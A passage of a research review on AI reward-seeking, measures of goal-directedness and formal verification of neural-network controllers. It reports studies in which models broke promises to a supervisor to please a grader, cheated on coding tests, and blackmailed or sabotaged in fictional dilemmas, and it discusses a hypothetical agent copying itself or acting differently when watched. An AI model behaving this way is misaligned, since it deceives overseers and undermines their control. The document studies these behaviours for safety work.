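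Reward seeking is different from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by actions the designers didn't intend. A model can seek reward and still behave as intended. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate. The researchers used documents instead of the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests and gave the answer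 they thought the evaluator wanted.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, in a task it could complete only by breaking that promise. The researchers applied this procedure to an early and a late stage of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
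|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown a difference in the opposite direction. The late model was already breaking its promise at about the higher rate before it read any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify records.

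The effect also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over four stages of the same run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law. The results changed much less when the documents set those other authorities against each other, which suggests that the later models had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

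To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the user or the leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, although the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers also tested a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests when trained by Redwood Research, a safety organisation. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original model and 86 in Redwood's version.

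Compared with the studies of evaluation awareness, this is better evidence of a different goal. Both copies faced the same task, so a cue in the prompt can't explain why their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference in both directions. But it doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The method also has a problem similar to that of finks, because training on the documents creates a new model, and the researchers have to assume that only its beliefs have changed.

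The finding that reward-seeking grew during training comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a forum post about a course project, reports that the same test on the open model Olmo 3 did not show the effect. This may be because the two models were trained differently, or because the test was faulty. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

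### Which training carries over

A model trained not to behave badly may learn to behave well only in situations like those in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, investigated this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions in 22% of cases.

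Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI system behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the answers in the training data also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers lowered it to about 1%.

The researchers got the same improvement from a dataset 1/28 the size, in which users, rather than the model, faced the ethical dilemmas and the model gave them careful advice. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader automated assessment than the models trained on the dilemmas. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step that rewrote them to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about that statement and stories of AI systems behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

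Two released models illustrate the agreement argument. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. A low test score was therefore weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere for Sonnet 4.5, because its training had targeted similar situations.

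Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came mostly from a gap in safety training, most of which had used ordinary chat. When the model had to act on its own with tools, it relied on expectations from its earlier training text, including science fiction about AI. Their results fit this explanation better than a persistent hidden goal. In their view, the model failed to carry good behaviour over to a new kind of situation, and training on the reasons for good behaviour seems to help it do so.

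### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, along with any other traits they share. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads in a population. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the trait's covariance with fitness, divided by average fitness. Suppose that 10% of a model's responses include reasoning about the grader, and that a round of training gives each of them 1.5 times the weight of the others. Their share rises to 0.15/1.05, or about 14%, even if the reward doesn't refer to that reasoning.

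Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a related framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to develop a hypothesis about one such pressure, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind earns reward in 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards may help in all of it. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it is very rare at first. This is a prediction about what training selects for, and it doesn't show that any particular model has a different goal. The o3 results are compatible with this prediction, but that experiment didn't compare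 more varied training with less.

The prediction is consistent with CoinRun, where more varied levels made the agent more likely to pursue the intended goal because some of them separated the coin from the end of the level. Variety can't separate reward from the grader's approval in this way, because the grader decides the reward in every training environment. Choosing levels by regret wouldn't help either if the grader's scores determined the regret, since a model that always earned the highest possible score from the grader would have none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is correct even in rare levels. Without that assumption, someone has to find cases where the grader is wrong and judge them by what the developers intended.

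## Measures of goal-directedness

According to Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. Researchers have since turned this idea and some alternatives into procedures for deciding whether a system is goal-directed or measuring how goal-directed it is. The procedures differ in how they handle chance, ability and counterfactuals, but none works from a system's inputs and outputs alone.

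### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a trajectory. Either the system is a device, which reacts to its situation by a fixed rule, or it is an agent, which acts to reach a goal. The observer supplies the trajectory, a set of possible devices, a set of possible goals and a model of the environment. Let M_d be the probability of the observed actions averaged over the possible devices, and M_g the same average over the possible agents. If the observer initially considers the two explanations equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

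P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The researchers tried this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move from its previous move and the kind of square in front of it, which allows more than 10^14 different rules. An agent headed for one of the balloons but sometimes made a wrong move. The researchers moved a marker along various paths and calculated the odds that each path came from an agent rather than a device.

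| Movement | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route has higher odds than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach and a long journey gives more evidence than a short one.

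The odds also depend on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the marker set off towards one balloon but turned towards a different one before arriving. The agent explanation was far better than the device explanation if the observer considered agents that could change their goals, and far worse otherwise. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

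The method would reveal little about the server agent, because policy B's rule is already so short that a goal could hardly describe it more briefly. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection and adds that the method considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but nobody would call it an agent.

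### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different consequences. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, ends up on that side with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it should start going left. It should also switch if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips.

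The procedure uses data from many such experiments. In each one, the experimenter changes one relationship, holds the others fixed and checks what else responds. The procedure then produces a diagram that labels some variables as decisions and others as goals. To separate goals from means, the experimenter also cuts links between variables. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change.

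They also use the adaptation test to question an earlier safety argument about recommender systems. According to that argument, a system has no reason to change a user's opinions if it chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. But developers usually fit such models to past data, which reflects how people's opinions shifted after they saw recommendations. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the system's choices. By the adaptation test, the system would therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

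A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room. Most trained networks aren't agents either, because their policies stay fixed after training. However, the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, and so is a training process that would have produced a different network for a different environment. Kenton and colleagues think that a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system.

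If the system includes the process that created it, inputs and outputs alone can't determine whether it is an agent. Two servers could run identical copies of policy B, one produced by training that rewarded copying and the other by a random number generator that happened to output the same weights. Only the first system would have adapted. If the creation process is left out, neither copy is an agent, even if both copy themselves whenever the load is high.

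### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to prediction and replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well two assumptions predict a policy's actions: that the policy is pursuing a certain goal with some degree of skill, and that it is acting at random.

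The goal is a utility function U, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. In a Markov decision process, a single number β identifies each of these policies. At β = 0, the policy is completely random. As β increases, it becomes better at achieving U, and as β falls below 0, it becomes better at avoiding it. If the system chooses among n actions at each step, the score of its policy π is

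MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π_β(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the predicted policy assigns to the action taken at step t, and E_π is the average over what happens when π runs in the environment. The logarithms are natural.

In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell which, and then moves one way or the other. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose that it heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

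1. For this single choice, π_β heads for the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.
2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. A random guess has a log probability of ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. This is the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. The maximum grows with the number of choices, because success across many choices is less likely to be an accident.

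### One policy in two environments

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy scores zero if its actions can't affect the utility. In that case, every policy achieves the same average utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is completely random. Predicting the system's actions from the goal is then no better than guessing.

Suppose someone seals the cheese in a glass box. The mouse still sees where the cheese is and heads for it every time, so it gives the same output for each input as before. But it now can't reach the cheese whatever it does, so its score falls from 0.69 to 0.

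The same can happen on the server. In a simplified version, the administrator account always leads to Copy and the ordinary account always leads to Done. If the utility is 1 for Copy and −1 for Done, a policy that always requests the administrator account scores 0.69. If an engineer blocks copying so that both accounts lead to Done, the same policy scores 0, although its parameters have not changed.

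Let c be any threshold above 0 and no higher than 0.69, and let C be any condition on the input-output map alone. The map satisfies C in both environments or in neither. But the policy's goal-directedness is at least c in one environment and below c in the other, so C must be wrong about one of them. Therefore, no constraint on the map alone can express "goal-directedness at least c". This remains true even if C is an infinite list of region specifications or compares several runs of the network, and even if the verifier can read every weight.

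The system's input could include a description of the environment. A mouse that could see the glass might behave differently, and its map would include that difference. The score would still depend on whether the description was true, and the map doesn't contain that information.

A better response is to fix the environment model in advance so that the score depends only on the policy. Even then, region specifications aren't enough, as the four deterministic policies for the original mouse show.

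| Move when the cheese is on the left | Move when the cheese is on the right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 0.69 |
| Right | Left | 0.69 |
| Left | Left | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 |

A list that accepts both policies that score zero must also accept the other two, as with the three agents on the watched server. A constraint that compares two runs can rule out those other two by requiring the same move wherever the cheese is, but we need the environment model to know that this is the right constraint.

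The score also depends on which situations arise. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if they differ in their first action and so spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest also measuring the score after deliberate changes to the environment, which would make it more like Kenton and colleagues' test.

### Which goals to consider

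The first two rows of the table have the same score even though one mouse always gets the cheese and the other always avoids it. MEG gives the same score to optimising and pessimising a utility because both are unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a simple correction is to make the score negative if the policy does worse than random. The difference matters for the server agent. The scores below use the same simplified server and utility as before, with loads spread evenly between 0 and 1.

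| Policy | Score for the goal of copying | With the sign correction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A, always ordinary | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Policy B, administrator above 0.9 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Always administrator | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Without the correction, a rule against high scores would reject policy A, which never copies itself. With the correction, policy B appears to mildly avoid copying itself, because it requests the administrator account in only a tenth of runs. But policy B scores 0.69 for the candidate goal of copying itself when the load exceeds 0.9 and finishing the task otherwise, and an overseer who didn't think of that goal would miss this.

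When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. The class has to be limited, because if utilities can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score from a utility that rewards doing what the policy does. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner relies on the same construction. We would therefore learn very little from a language model's score for producing the text it produces.

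Both versions of the measure were tested in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. When the goal was a single square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward. When the goal was three squares long, the optimal policy for that reward scored only 16.8, since more policies do well at an easier goal. A search over utility functions represented by a small neural network gave scores between 32 and 36 for every size of goal. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behavior better than the true one.

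For the single square, the search found a score of only 34.3, although the true reward had given 37.8. A perfect search over all utility functions of the state would have found at least 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues note that their method gives only a lower bound when the utilities come from a neural network. A safety specification would need an upper bound, because a lower bound can show that a system's goal-directedness exceeds some limit but not that it stays within it.

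They also prove a result that makes choosing goals a little easier. If the account that an agent obtains completely determines whether it ends in Copy, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the account as it is towards Copy. An overseer can therefore look for near-term evidence instead of waiting for the final outcome. However, the score doesn't distinguish an agent that wants the account for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

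*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that doesn't require choosing a particular goal. One version compares two ways of generating a policy. The first draws a random reward function and solves for a near-optimal policy, and the second draws a policy at random. This version is the probability of getting a given policy the first way divided by the probability of getting it the second way. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. In small decision processes with ten states, the most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often. The measure still requires a choice of distribution over reward functions, and finding the near-optimal policies requires knowing the environment's transitions.

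### Ability and effort

A system that fails at a task may not be trying, or may not be able to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how much of its ability a model uses:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Each result is an average over many runs. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. If random choices would give a height of 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and it achieves 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A weak model can score 1 by using its abilities fully. If no action affects the result, the formula gives 0/0 and the score is undefined.

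Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with an inaccurate instrument and stack the two tallest |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known heights into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible |
| Plan and execute | Also build the towers, while 20% of moves go wrong and irrelevant text sometimes appears |
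| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance |

To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers tested it on each part of a task separately. For information gathering, they asked it to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks.

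No model clearly used its full ability on the information-gathering or combined tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the gap between their performance and their ability was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

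The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them. The score also differs from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so their scores were lower. In most tests, Gemini models did better when they worked through the same steps one by one in a long conversation than when they attempted the whole task, so text length doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

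All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the rankings are weak evidence about current systems, though the method still applies. The method measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt. A low score could mean a model was pursuing something else, such as finishing quickly, and a high score doesn't rule out other goals. An agent that also copied itself could still score 1 if the copying didn't make it do the task any worse.

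A model may also make mistakes because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, as it moved through grids with walls. They trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. They conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

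That is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the effect. In an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so an inaccurate map will make some mistakes look right by chance. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map and about 87% on the real grid, so the map explained the moves less well. In preliminary experiments, the researchers altered the model's choices only when they changed the activations in every layer at once, so it isn't clear that the model uses the information they decoded.

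The study also found signs that more than the stated goal influenced the model's behavior. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from games that keys usually help.

### Observers and frames

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that these measures can't be objective because they describe how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. In one example, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. No way of moving is better than any other, so MEG gives both a determined search and aimless wandering a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get there. Scheffler's example of the search for the Holy Grail raised a similar problem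 for the feedback theory of purpose. MacDermott and colleagues can accept the mouse example because they treat the score as evidence of a goal and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show that there is no goal.

Another objection is that the same behaviour may fit broader and narrower descriptions of a goal. In one grid, the mouse might act the same way whether it wants any cheese, this piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so the observer needs a theory of how they reason about each other. The calculations can also grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

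Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that nobody can decide whether a system is an agent without first making four choices:

- where the boundary between the system and its environment lies,
- which causal variables determine whether the system is the source of its actions,
- what makes a goal meaningful, since even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the "goal" of setting the temperature to 20,
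- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

They call these choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work. The other measures provide examples, though. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system in which an actor chooses moves and a critic predicts rewards. They find two agents if the diagram includes the critic's advice, and one if it leaves the advice out. MacDermott and colleagues found that Kenton and colleagues' procedure can detect an agent in one diagram of the mouse but not in another, depending on whether the diagram includes separate variables for how the environment works.

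These objections rule out a single score that belongs to a system regardless of how anyone describes it, but researchers can still measure goal-directedness relative to a stated frame. The speed of a car also depends on a frame of reference, and people who agree on the frame can agree on the speed. The comparison is imperfect because physics has rules for converting speeds between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues think it is unclear how to choose a frame for agency. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers make their assumptions prominent and apply the measures in suitable settings.

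The purpose of a safety specification can guide some of the choices. The server's operators are worried about Copy and Lock, so the candidate goals should include both. The operators could then specify an environment model, a distribution of loads and a class of utility functions, and require a policy to score below c for every function in the class. Two auditors who calculated the score exactly would get the same answer. That answer would apply to the real server only if the model included every route to Copy and Lock, and a proof about the network can't establish that it does.

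## Guarantees over whole trajectories

Once operators write down a model of the environment, a verifier can check it together with the network, so that a proof covers whole trajectories. How much this achieves depends on the kind of requirement and on how well the environment model matches the world.

### Kinds of requirement

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A trajectory violates a safety property at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. A trajectory that hasn't yet satisfied a liveness property may still do so later. A hyperproperty relates several trajectories, so judging whether it holds requires looking at more than one.

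| Requirement on the server agent | Kind | What would show a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Never reach Copy or Lock | Safety | One trajectory, from the moment it reaches either state |
| Reach Done within ten steps | Safety | One trajectory, after ten steps without Done |
| Eventually reach Done | Liveness | A trajectory that never gets there, however long it runs |
| After any order to stop, eventually reach Off | Liveness | A trajectory in which an order never takes effect |
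| Request the same account whether or not operators are watching | Hyperproperty | Two runs that differ |

Many practical requirements combine these kinds. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes reach-avoid requirements, such as a vehicle getting from one place to another without hitting anything. It also gives the example of a robot that must take the shortest path to its destination. Although a single path shows whether the robot arrived, checking that the path was the shortest requires comparing it with the other possible paths, so this requirement is a hyperproperty.

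Most attempts to define goals, including plasticity and the goal-directedness score of MacDermott and colleagues, also compare several runs. But it is a plain safety property that Copy and Lock, the outcomes the server's operators fear, never happen. An overseer who can't specify a goal may still be able to specify the outcomes that would make it dangerous.

Monotonicity in a loan-approval network is also a hyperproperty, and verifiers can check it by comparing two copies of the network. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) extends this technique to other hyperproperties with two small hand-built networks. The first generates the inputs to compare, and the second checks whether the outputs relate as they should. The same idea works for trajectories, but the verifier then has to follow two copies of both the environment and the network.

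### Following a set of states through time

Verifiers usually prove a safety property over a limited period by reachability analysis, which tracks every state the system could be in. In its simplest form, the analysis has four steps:

1. Draw a box that contains every possible starting state.
2. Bound the network's outputs over the whole box, as in ordinary network verification.
3. Apply the environment model to every combination of state and output that the bounds allow, and draw a new box around the results.
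4. Check whether the new box overlaps the unsafe states. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the new box.

For example, suppose a network sets a car's brakes every 0.05 seconds as the car approaches an obstacle. The car is 20 to 21 metres away and moving at 10 to 11 metres per second. A verifier has shown that the network will slow the car by 4 to 6 metres per second squared at any distance and speed in those ranges. One step later, the car is 19.45 to 20.5 metres away and moving at 9.7 to 10.8 metres per second, so both ranges are slightly wider.

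The new box also contains states that the car can't be in. A car at 19.45 metres must have started at 11 metres per second, so it can't have slowed to 9.7. The box keeps the range of each quantity but loses the relation between them, and the next step starts from every state in the box, including the impossible ones. The proof is valid if no box touches the unsafe states. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist only of impossible states.

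These errors can compound quickly. Suppose the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees at each step. The square's area never changes, but the smallest upright box around the turned square has twice the area. If the analysis continues from that box, the computed area doubles at every step, and after ten steps it is 1,024 times the true area. Control engineers call this the wrapping effect.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured the effect for a simulated rover with one obstacle. They compared their own method, which solves an equation on a fine grid of states, with a popular tool that tracks sets. Both calculated the set of states from which a collision might be possible. The popular tool's set was 1.86 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second and 3.17 times as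 large for 2.5 seconds. The grid method avoids much of the wrapping, but the rover had only three state variables, and the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce the error in two ways. Their tool, CLIPPER, can express later states in terms of the starting state, which preserves some of the relations that boxes lose. It can also divide the set of states into smaller pieces, at the start and at later steps, and analyse each piece separately. On two test systems, dividing the set at later steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than dividing only the starting set into the same number of pieces.

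They tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. These are some of the results:

| System | State variables | Hidden nodes in network | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 steps (5 s) | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Spacecraft attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 steps (3 s) | Proved in 3.5 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 500 | 50 steps (10 s) | Proved in 79 s |
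| Robot navigation, standard network | 4 | 128 | 30 steps (6 s) | Proved in 865 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | 20 steps (2 s) | Set computed in 15 s; requirement false |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 steps (5 s) | Inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 steps (40 s) | Inconclusive |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight problems whose requirements appear to be true. None of the five other tools proved a requirement that CLIPPER couldn't. On the unicycle, an older tool of a similar design took about four and a half hours. But the horizons are still short, and the networks are tiny compared with those that verifiers can handle without an environment. The proofs also apply to versions of the systems that move in discrete steps, so they don't cover what happens between steps.

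CLIPPER can also split a node of the network into cases, but it never did so on these problems because most of the error came from the environment's dynamics. On the unicycle, only seven of the 500 nodes ever had any uncertainty about which case applied.

In a further test, a network controlled a car's emergency brakes using simulated camera images. Earlier work had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues proved 1,116 of these safe. For 1,105 of them, the proof didn't need to examine the network's weights, because drag slows the car enough to prevent a crash within the time covered, even if the network never brakes.

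### Guarantees without a time limit

Reachability analysis usually gets harder as the horizon gets longer, but a safety proof that uses an invariant covers every horizon. An invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system stays safe forever. To prove that a set is invariant, a verifier only has to check a single step, using the region specification that for every state in the set, the network chooses an action that keeps the system in the set.

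This is the best argument for input-output constraints. Trajectories matter, but the choice of region and permitted outputs accounts for everything about time and the environment. We then only have to prove a statement about the network of the same form as φ3.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this idea into a general method, VerSAILLE. It has three stages:

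1. Someone proves that a control envelope is safe for unlimited time. An envelope specifies which actions are safe in each state and leaves the choice between them open. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion.
2. Software converts the envelope into a formula that relates each state to its permitted actions. The region specification requires the network to satisfy this formula at every state in the invariant.
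3. A network verifier checks the specification. If it holds, every action the network takes is one that the envelope permits, so the safety proof applies to the network too.

Their running example is a car that follows another. If it closes the gap at speed v and can brake at rate B, it needs a distance of v²/2B to stop closing. With v = 10 metres per second and B = 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. If the controller makes a new decision every half second, coasting until the next decision uses up another 5 metres. A simple envelope would therefore allow coasting only when the gap is more than 15 metres. The v² term makes this rule nonlinear, and most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues built a second tool that replaces such rules with linear approximations and uses exact reasoning where the approximations are inconclusive.

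For aircraft, the researchers took earlier research that had established which climb and descent advisories are safe, and used it to derive specifications for the networks in a standard test problem on vertical collision avoidance. In some scenarios, the networks satisfied the specifications, which proved them safe for unlimited time. In others, the tool found every region in which a network violated them, and developers can use that information to retrain the network or add a fallback. Satisfying VerSAILLE's specifications rules out collisions in the model because they follow from a proof about how aircraft move, whereas φ3 expresses a judgment about what good advice looks like.

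### A proof about drug doses

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a network that sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 nodes. Every 12 hours, it receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose. The concentration must never exceed a limit, C_safe, however many doses the patient receives.

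In their model, the concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then falls, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. Let c be the current concentration, f(c) the dose the network chooses, and k the peak concentration per unit of dose. The network must satisfy

c + k·f(c) ≤ C_safe

for every c from 0 to C_safe and every permitted value of the other inputs. If the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 12, for example, the new dose may add at most 8 at its peak. This is a linear constraint, so the network verifier Marabou can check it.

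The rest of the argument is an induction over doses, which the researchers checked in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit up to the next dose. If doses are far enough apart, every earlier dose has passed its peak, so its contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most k·f(c), and the constraint ensures that this addition keeps the total within the limit until the following dose. The same reasoning then applies to that dose.

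The proof relies on a simplified model that treats the body as a single container and assumes that the patient takes the drug by mouth, although hospitals usually treat severe infections with intravenous vancomycin. The theorem counts only the doses that the system gives, not any drug already in the blood at the start. The same induction could probably include that drug if its concentration was already falling. The Rocq proof also assumes Marabou's result without checking it independently.

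The requirement covers safety but not liveness. A network that gave every patient almost no vancomycin would satisfy it without curing anyone. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections.

### What such constraints can express

Safety properties suit region specifications unusually well. Suppose the environment model has finitely many states and the agent can see the current state. Start with all the states that aren't unsafe, and remove any state in which every action could lead outside the set. Repeat this until no more states can be removed. Call the remaining set W, and require the agent, in every state of W, to choose an action that can't lead out of W.

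Any policy that starts in W and satisfies this requirement is safe forever. Conversely, a policy that is certain to avoid the unsafe states can never leave W, because every policy has some chance of reaching an unsafe state from any state outside W. The requirement therefore rejects a safe policy only if the policy violates it in a state the policy never visits. For a safety property in a known model, this is very close to the "if and only if" that a specification of goal pursuit would need.

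Liveness is harder to guarantee. Suppose each of two machines can either finish a task or pass it to the other. Either machine may pass the task on if the other finishes it. A list of region specifications that allows both arrangements must allow each machine to pass the task on, so it also allows them to pass it back and forth forever.

One solution is to require progress at every step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) explains how to do this with a function V that is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else. A verifier checks that V falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step from every state in a region. If the fraction is 10%, V drops below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. This guarantees that the system approaches the target, but it rejects policies that would reach it by a less direct route. For the two machines,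 we would have to decide in advance which one may pass the task on.

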